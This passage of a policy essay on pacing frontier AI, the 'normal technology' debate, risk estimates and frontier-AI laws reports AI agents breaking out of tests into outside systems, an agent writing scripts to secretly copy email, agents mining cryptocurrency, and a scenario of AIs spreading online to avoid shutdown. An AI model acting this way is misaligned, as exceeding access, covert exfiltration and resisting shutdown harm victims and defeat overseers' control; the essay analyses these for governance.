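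A promise by one company leaves the other free to race. If A keeps a promise to be cautious, B can still get 4 by moving fast, and A gets 1, which is worse than if it had raced too. A binding rule on both gives each 3. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule while refusing to slow down alone. The rule would have to cover every serious competitor, which a national law cannot do if one of them is abroad.

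The dilemma is less severe if the companies face it repeatedly. The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment kept prices high because each responded to the other's cuts, and two developers might keep each other cautious in a similar way. If any breach leads to a permanent race, then with the numbers in the table, each company does better by staying cautious as long as it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But each has to notice quickly when the other speeds up, and a lead won in one round must not be decisive. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since rivals who agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel.

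Amodei thinks the market can reward caution too, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If a reputation for caution brought in recruits and customers worth more than 1 in the table, a developer would gain from caution even without a regulator.

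The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence as well as good practice, and is encouraging others to do both. Amodei accepts part of this, saying that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

The pauses do not fit the table, which predicts that no company would slow down alone. The real payoffs were most likely different just after the break-in, when carrying on would have risked another scandal and pausing meant giving up a lead of only two weeks. Longer delays are a harder test of whether developers will slow down by choice. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and no developer has yet voluntarily given up anything close to that.

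### A letter, an essay and an accord

Many people inside these companies have concluded that they need outside help. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

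The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the means to slow down, without asking anyone to do so. OpenAI said in a statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that frontier model development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and because of what happened at Hugging Face. He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed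 only to the first step. Amodei says parts of the second are legally difficult and need government support.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the first step, which is some evidence for a race to the top. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

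These are real powers, and Anthropic granted them within about a month of the essay. But Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and each company chooses its own reviewers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in its lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. In thezvi's judgement, the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A public inspector would also have to protect them, but the company could not choose the inspector or end the arrangement.

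On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on one page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They also promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems.

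Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord "is not a new AI law" (Kumari, *US AI accord*), and it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could hire auditors of very different quality and both meet its terms. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

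| Document | What it asks or promises | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Asks the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI | Nobody, since it is a request |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Promises access for outside evaluators at Anthropic, and asks for coordination between companies and governments | Anthropic for the promise; governments for the rest, if they agree |
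| White House accord, 29 September | Promises internal controls, an outside evaluator and oversight by the board at six companies | Each company, through its own board |

Existing law might still apply if a company breaks a promise. If a company falsely told its customers that independent evaluators had checked its models, a state could accuse it of misleading consumers, much as eight states have accused OpenAI over ChatGPT. But the accord is so vague that a clear breach would be hard to prove, and a company can avoid the problem by changing its policy openly, as Anthropic did in February.

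By November Amodei was asking for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. thezvi quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". It is awkward to argue that the companies' good judgement makes a regulator unnecessary when the head of one of the most safety-minded among them thinks that judgement is not enough.

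### Whether the alarm is self-interested

A sceptic can reply that a large AI company has a commercial reason to want regulation, because it can afford lawyers and auditors and a small competitor may not be able to. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20m a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40bn and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100m. Alarm about AI may also help to sell it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share listing while it called for slower progress. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's September essay, and reports that China's *Global Times* saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American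 monopoly.

The suspicion is fair, and Amodei's words give it some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If all developers slow down equally, the leaders tend to stay ahead, and Anthropic is one of them.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal are harder to explain as self-interest. He says that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal bill, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability. A company looking for protection from the law would want a weak federal statute that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

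His claims need to be checked separately from his motives, because a self-interested witness can still be telling the truth. His account of the Hugging Face attack largely holds up, since Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' messages and transcripts. He also fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not derive this forecast from any measurement, so it deserves much less weight. The proposals can also be judged on their own merits. A duty to tell a victim about a break-in would have helped Australia even if every executive who favours one cared only about the share price. The risk to small competitors is a good reason to limit the more expensive duties to companies with the most capable models, but not to let those companies go without inspection.

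President Trump rejects the warnings themselves. He has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. His view that "whoever wins AI wins" gives him one reason to say so, but his motive does not settle whether he is right. Nobody has observed a takeover, so it is reasonable to doubt one. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did happen, and two weeks after his September remark Trump signed an accord in which companies promise to prevent such things.

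A capable head of government could act faster than a legislature, but first has to know that something has happened. Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach three months after it occurred, and only because OpenAI had decided to send an email.

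## "AI as normal technology" and how serious the threat is

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case than President Trump's that the danger from AI is unexceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their other examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, so they aren't claiming that AI is unimportant.

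"AI as Normal Technology" disputes how exceptional the threat is, but it doesn't claim that AI needs no rules. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell expected the word "normal" to cause misinterpretation. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the word because calling AI normal may help to make it normal.

### Speed, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to be built into products, which people and firms then have to adopt. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates these stages with coding, where large language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who write simple apps with it are early adopters. A new model may appear every few months, but a hospital that wants to use one has to choose a product, retrain its staff, rewrite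 its procedures and satisfy regulators. Electricity also took decades to transform the economy, since factory owners bought electric motors long before they worked out how to arrange a factory around them.

"AI as normal technology" also distinguishes capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning how far it can change the world. A model that devises brilliant trading strategies has no power over a bank's money until somebody connects it to an account. The paper argues that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with AI, and that superintelligence as people usually describe it is incoherent. It also makes a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

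On this view, a company can control an AI system without having to give it the right values. It can audit the system before using it, monitor it while it runs, restrict its access to what the task requires and install an automatic cut-off. Engineers already do these things with machinery and computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

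However, AI could be dangerous even if organisations adopt it slowly. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but still thought its risks abnormal, because developers don't know what a new model will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute. They agreed that attackers can use AI without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. In their view, the risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

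"AI as normal technology" calls this preparation resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a while a 15-year-old could bring down a leading shopping site. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying people to report flaws and learning to distribute repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders became some of their main users.

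The alternative is nonproliferation, which means preventing most people from getting dangerous capabilities. It worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can keep frontier capabilities from the public for a few months at most. A longer delay would require ever stricter controls, and a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat all of them.

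### The rules they accept and the rules they reject

| Kapoor and Narayanan's view | Measures |
|---|---|
| They support | Transparency and audit requirements; legal protection for safety researchers; screening of synthetic biology orders; security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids; liability for companies whose agents do harm |
| They consider relatively modest | Voluntary tests before release; export controls on chips |
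| They oppose | Licensing that gives a government continuing authority over which models companies may release; restrictions on open-weight models; control by emergency order |

They judge how extraordinary a measure is by asking whether it restricts an activity before there is evidence of harm, whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. All three seem to apply to the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for every customer. Officials feared what others might do with the model, but the order restricted its developer, and no legislature had approved it.

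A duty to report break-ins by a company's own agents is very different. It restricts nothing, would go through a legislature, and falls on the company whose system did the damage. The worry about burdening an innocent toolmaker makes sense when a stranger misuses a model, but it has little force in OpenAI's case in July 2026, because no stranger was involved.

A weakness of resilience, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, is that it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to repair their defences. The US federal government is not known for doing this well, and restricting a few companies is easier. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but it won't protect a small hospital with old software unless someone funds the repairs.

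### From an unintended error to a catastrophe

People who think the threat is exceptional usually have in mind a longer chain of events than one break-in. Their argument has five premises.

1. AI systems become able to act widely in the world.
2. Their goals can differ from what people meant.
3. They get access to important systems.
4. Nobody catches their errors in time.
5. The result can be irreversible.

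The year's agents have broken into companies and run for days, so it is hard to deny that AI systems can act in the world, at least through computers. It is less certain how much further this will go, because a system that excels at hacking may be poor at work that requires judgement or physical skill, and one that passes a test may still be unreliable in use.

There is now plenty of evidence that a model's goals can go wrong. Much of it comes from reward hacking, but some cases are stranger. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*, the agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training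 meant to make models resist manipulation. Almost a year earlier, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model had seen agents try to mine cryptocurrency. These episodes do not show that any model has a lasting aim of its own. In most known cases, a model pursued a task it was given in a way nobody wanted.

Companies give agents access for ordinary commercial reasons. An agent that helps an accountant, for example, needs to open the accounts. But the most sensitive industries are also cautious, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Hindustan Times reports that several US banks are restricting what their agents can reach, and that India's central bank has proposed that the firms it regulates be able to suspend or deactivate a model. Such limits work only if the agent stays within them, and OpenAI's agents did not stay within theirs in July.

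The July break-in is also the best evidence that people can miss an error, because OpenAI's staff restarted the test despite several warnings. But the agents left a lot of evidence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said in *TI pioneer*, from the Estonian broadcaster ERR, that agents had so far behaved as naively as children robbing a bank. He thinks they will eventually hide their tracks well enough to avoid detection.

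The premise about irreversible results has the least direct support. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and nothing that happened in 2026 was beyond repair. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases in which it would be impossible. Russell's own example belongs in the first group. In a talk reported in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagined that AI systems had spread through the internet to avoid being shut down. People could still stop them by shutting down the internet, but supply chains would collapse, and thousands or even millions of people might die. Such a disaster would be terrible even though humanity could recover from it, so the argument for oversight depends less on irreversibility than its supporters tend to assume.

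None of the five premises requires a person or a machine to be malicious. Russell compares the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Malice could leave fewer premises to establish, because someone who deliberately gives an agent a destructive goal makes the second premise true.

### How the predictions have fared

The economic prediction has done well so far. In May 2026 Thompson found average growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. But this is weak evidence for the thesis, because the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of fast progress, placed the decisive events in 2027 and later. If a normal-looking economy in mid-2026 had a 95% chance under the slow view and a 70% chance under the fast view, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now put the slow one at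 58%.

The record on capability favours the critics, especially in hacking, where models improved faster than the trend the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated. Russell also says that an OpenAI system solved 400 important mathematics problems in a few days. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. The persuasion prediction is harder to test than it looks, because an experiment in which a model changes people's political opinions does not show that it can make them act against their interests.

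Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 arguing that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. It is based on two case studies, which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle how close AI is to improving itself, and newer models have appeared since.

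Kapoor and Narayanan's most important update came on 14 September, after the Hugging Face break-in. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit to three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at something like hacking.

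The admission about precautions damages the thesis most, because ordinary means of control work only if people use them. Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and they are probably right, but OpenAI had the money and expertise to apply those methods and did not. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on control, tools that put existing research into practice, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. In May they had praised resilience for imposing no costs on AI companies, but by September they regarded standards for self-governance as a key way to "pace the frontier", in Amodei's phrase.

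They also say that an important part of the thesis has held up. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, with warnings before serious harm, and the public did learn about rogue agents while the agents were still clumsy and the damage was small. This is true, but it happened partly because companies chose to warn people, and some victims had noticed nothing themselves. Gradual progress gives society time to react only if somebody finds the early failures and reports them.

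AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. The events of 2026 do not settle the last claim. Better control would have stopped the agents that planned openly on a message board, but that is little evidence about whether it would stop agents that can conceal their plans. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that control is an unsolved problem for more capable agents, but think extra money will achieve more in control than in alignment. Their critics think control will fail without alignment. Both sides would have wanted OpenAI to monitor the agents on the message board more closely.

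### What experts expect

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a lasting loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI presented its first report in September. According to Hindustan Times, the report defines loss of control in practical terms, as the point at which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for some days in July. The definition is useful because people can apply it without invoking science fiction or debating what machines want, but it does not indicate how likely loss of control is.

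In November Russell told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median skilled forecaster in 2047. Part of the gap between these dates and Russell's comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to beat a top-tenth professional at every mainly non-physical occupation. The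 institute has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These dates are forecasts of capability, though people often quote them as if they measured danger. They are relevant mainly to the first of the five premises. In the invented example below, each percentage is the chance of a step given that the steps above it have already happened.

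| Step | Worried reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can act widely in the world | 95% | 90% |
| Some pursue goals that nobody meant | 80% | 60% |
| They get access to important systems | 90% | 80% |
| Nobody catches the error in time | 20% | 5% |
| The damage is irreversible | 20% | 2% |
| All five | 2.7% | 0.04% |

The two readers almost agree about capability, yet one thinks catastrophe is about 60 times as likely as the other does. Nearly all of the difference comes from their estimates of whether people would catch the error and whether they could recover. If the doubtful reader became certain that AI would act widely in the world, that reader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise only from 0.043% to 0.048%. Capability could still matter more than this suggests, because a more capable agent may also be harder to catch.

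Some people do estimate the chance of catastrophe directly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in reply to a departing colleague that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In February, Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but she too wanted work on the risks to start before it was too late.

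In the same article, Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell compared such estimates with the standard for Europe's nuclear plants, which he said must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Some companies speak of a 10–20% risk of extinction, and engineers had privately told him 60% or 70%, so he said the AI industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His figures give a smaller factor, because even if the whole risk fell in a single year, 10% would be one million times the nuclear limit and 70% would be seven million times. The larger problem is the lack of data behind the estimates. Engineers can calculate a reactor's failure rate from tests of its pumps and valves, but they have no comparable record from which to calculate the risk that AI destroys civilisation. In an essay from July 2024, Narayanan and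 Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims that the risk is close to zero, as well as estimates of 10%.

### What small incidents are evidence of

The incidents of 2026, which happened in real companies rather than laboratories, are strong evidence that agents can pursue unintended goals, cross the boundaries that developers set, and go unnoticed for weeks. After three of them, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the situation at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control, which runs from 0 to 4. According to the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use.

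Reported incidents are much weaker evidence of how often loss of control happens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. If people were running twice as many agents by August, the rate per agent would have fallen by almost half. During those 30 days, OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which probably led people to look for incidents and report them.

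The incidents also do not show that a catastrophe will follow. A clumsy break-in and a collapse of the financial system may have different causes, and defences that stop one may not stop the other. To cause such a collapse, an agent would have to be more capable than those in the incidents, reach more important systems, and escape detection or survive attempts to stop it. Each repair made after a small failure makes this somewhat less likely. For example, OpenAI has tightened its isolation since July.

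Yet the lack of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either. If disasters happen at random at a constant average rate r per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 3. A year without a disaster therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only an average rate above about three a year. Ten years without one would still be compatible with a disaster every three or four years. AI's abilities are also changing too fast for anyone to assume a constant rate.

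For this reason, the size of the harm in July is a poor guide to how seriously to take the incident. A better guide is which barriers failed and whether more capable agents would meet any others. OpenAI's isolation failed and people misread the alarms, which is a worrying sign about its controls, but the victim's own defences eventually worked, and that is mildly encouraging about resilience.

### Cheap measures and expensive ones

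People who disagree this much about the probability of disaster can still agree on some policies, because they may all put the probability above the level that justifies those policies. Let p be the chance of a disaster in a given year, s the share of that chance that a policy removes, L the loss if the disaster happens and C the policy's annual cost. The policy is worth having if p × s × L is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than C/(s × L).

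Two past disasters give a sense of L. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports Russell's estimates that Chernobyl cost roughly $1 trillion in today's money and killed about 4,000 people, and that Covid cost $16 trillion and killed 20 million. Russell thinks a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's finances for weeks could be on the scale of Chernobyl. The costs and effects of the two measures below are invented.

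| | Testing and incident reporting | Tight limits on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $0.1bn | $500bn |
| Share of the risk removed | 10% | 50% |
| Lowest annual probability that justifies it, for a $1 trillion disaster | 0.1% | 100% |
| Lowest annual probability that justifies it, for a $16 trillion disaster | 0.006% | 6% |

Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. If that is ten times too high, the chance is 0.1% a year, just enough to justify testing and reporting even for the smaller disaster. If it is a hundred times too high, testing and reporting would still be justified for a disaster as costly as Covid. But a 1% annual chance of a $16 trillion disaster would not justify the tight limits. The table leaves out the value of the lives lost, which would lower every threshold, and the ordinary accidents that testing would also prevent.

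Extinction would be worse than any sum in the table, but a tiny chance of it does not by itself justify every measure meant to prevent it. Tight limits might push development towards less careful countries or keep the best models from defenders, and a tiny chance that the limits themselves led to extinction would count just as heavily against them. With stakes that large, the case for a measure depends on whether it makes disaster more or less likely, and nobody has good evidence about this for drastic measures. A modest duty to test and report is less exposed to this problem because it rules out few options and helps to supply the evidence.

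Russell wants more than modest duties. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He would instead make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it, as aircraft and drug makers do. If a careful company can provide that proof in a month, the delay is tolerable, but if nobody knows how to provide it, the rule is in effect a ban and has to meet the higher threshold.

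The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes a related argument that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep society's options open. It makes sense to prepare for a decision before knowing whether one will be needed. A government that has already hired experts and written a fair procedure for suspending a dangerous model can wait for better evidence before using the procedure.

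Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that such powers tend to grow, and they ask supporters of drastic measures to state in advance where they would stop. A law could address this by specifying what evidence officials need to suspend a model, how long the suspension lasts and who hears the company's appeal. According to Gilman, the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was issued without detailed reasons and stood for a couple of weeks.

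## Laws that require oversight without proof of intent

The first laws for frontier AI mostly require developers to assess dangers, publish their safety rules and report certain incidents. These requirements are more modest than a power to suspend a model. A company can break them without wishing anyone harm, much as a driver can break the speed limit on an empty road. The four most important are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

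A company's state of mind still matters under some provisions. The European Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and California excuses a misleading statement about risk if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. But if a company fails to report an incident on time, neither California's nor New York's law requires proof that the failure was deliberate or that anyone intended the incident.

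### Duties, deadlines and penalties

All of these laws apply to the largest models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and puts most duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500m. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures. The source for Illinois's reporting deadlines and penalties is Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's brief.

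| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits January 2028 |
| Who has duties | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Frontier developers, mainly large ones |
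| Before release | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure it | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
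| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Yearly independent auditor; emergency management agency; attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation |

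The state laws require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. In California, the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York requires the same frameworks and reports as California. According to DLA Piper (2026), the two laws differed in only a few ways, so Illinois legislators had few choices to make between them.

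California's law makes some voluntary commitments enforceable, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that ignores its own framework. But the developer can still weaken that framework. If it dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, California would require it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but could not make it keep the promise.

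California had earlier considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing and made developers strictly liable. The governor vetoed it over fears for the state's competitiveness (Fisher Phillips, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Illinois has since become the first state to require yearly independent audits, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

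The European regulator has stronger powers. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply and sets deadlines of two to 15 days for incident reports, depending on the harm.

The penalties differ even more. A company with annual revenue of $40bn could face a European fine of up to $1.2bn. California's maximum fine is $1m, about what OpenAI was spending every two days in October to search its records for unauthorised activity. If concealing an incident saved a company $10m in lost business, a single California fine would not outweigh the saving, even if the state was certain to find out. The publicity from a lawsuit might worry the company more than the fine.

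### A break-in during testing

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer large enough to fall under all four laws runs a hacking test on an unreleased model. On 1 March an agent leaves the test environment, uses stolen passwords to enter a software company's servers and copies its files. The developer's staff discover this on 20 March. Nobody is injured, and the software company loses $5m.

| | Before the break-in | During it | After it | If the model is never released |
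|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | No fixed rule for stopping a test | Report a "serious incident" | Mostly outside the Act |
| California | Framework covering internal use; risk summaries to the state every three months | Only what the framework promises | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days | Still covered, but no transparency report |
| New York | Same as California | Only what the framework promises | Report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours | Still covered, but no transparency report |
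| Illinois | Framework covering internal use | Only what the framework promises | Report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours | Framework still covers internal use |

The state laws emphasize release, but they also address unreleased models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risks from internal use among the subjects of an Illinois framework, as do the laws in California and New York. But developers publish transparency reports only when they deploy a model. In California and New York, lending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so this model could be tested for months without a report.

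The AI Act is weaker here because its model rules apply to companies that put models on the European market. If a developer plans to sell a model in Europe, the Commission expects the developer to manage the model's risks from the start of its main training run. A model that a company keeps in-house for research is largely outside the rules. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on such a model.

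None of the laws specifies when staff must stop the test. If the developer commits in its framework to halting any test whose agents exceed their limits, and the staff let it continue, a state could seek a penalty. If the framework contains no such commitment, the staff may let the test continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

The reporting duty depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California and New York. It covers four things:

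1. Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury.
2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in one incident.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

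A $5m break-in with no injuries does not appear to fit the first three. It fits the fourth only if the agent also deceived its developer, say by falsifying its logs, and the deception revealed a greater danger of catastrophe. The developer would then have to report by 23 March in New York and by 4 April in California. Otherwise it would not have to report the break-in. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore not have required a report under SB 53, which was already in force.

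If the model was already on sale in Europe, the developer would have to decide whether the break-in was a serious incident. The AI Act's definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Signatories to the code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the break-in might count as one.

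California's and New York's laws also don't require the developer to tell the software company. They exempt incident reports from public records requests, so the victim could not get the report from the state either. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's and Illinois's laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, so the victim cannot sue under either one.

Earlier reporting would have limited benefit. With a deadline of 15 days from when OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach, Australia would have waited 69 days instead of 83. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the wait to 57 days.

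Legislators had a reason to define incidents narrowly, because a broad definition could bring a state office more trivial reports than it could handle. If one test run in 1,200 overstepped its limits, a developer with a million runs would have to send 833 reports. A duty to report only agents that reached an outsider's systems would produce far fewer. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts about 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, so the narrower duty would have produced roughly 15 reports in four months. He thinks the true total of unauthorised actions is over 80, but a small office could still read the resulting reports.

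### The White House demand and the guidance on "control incidents"

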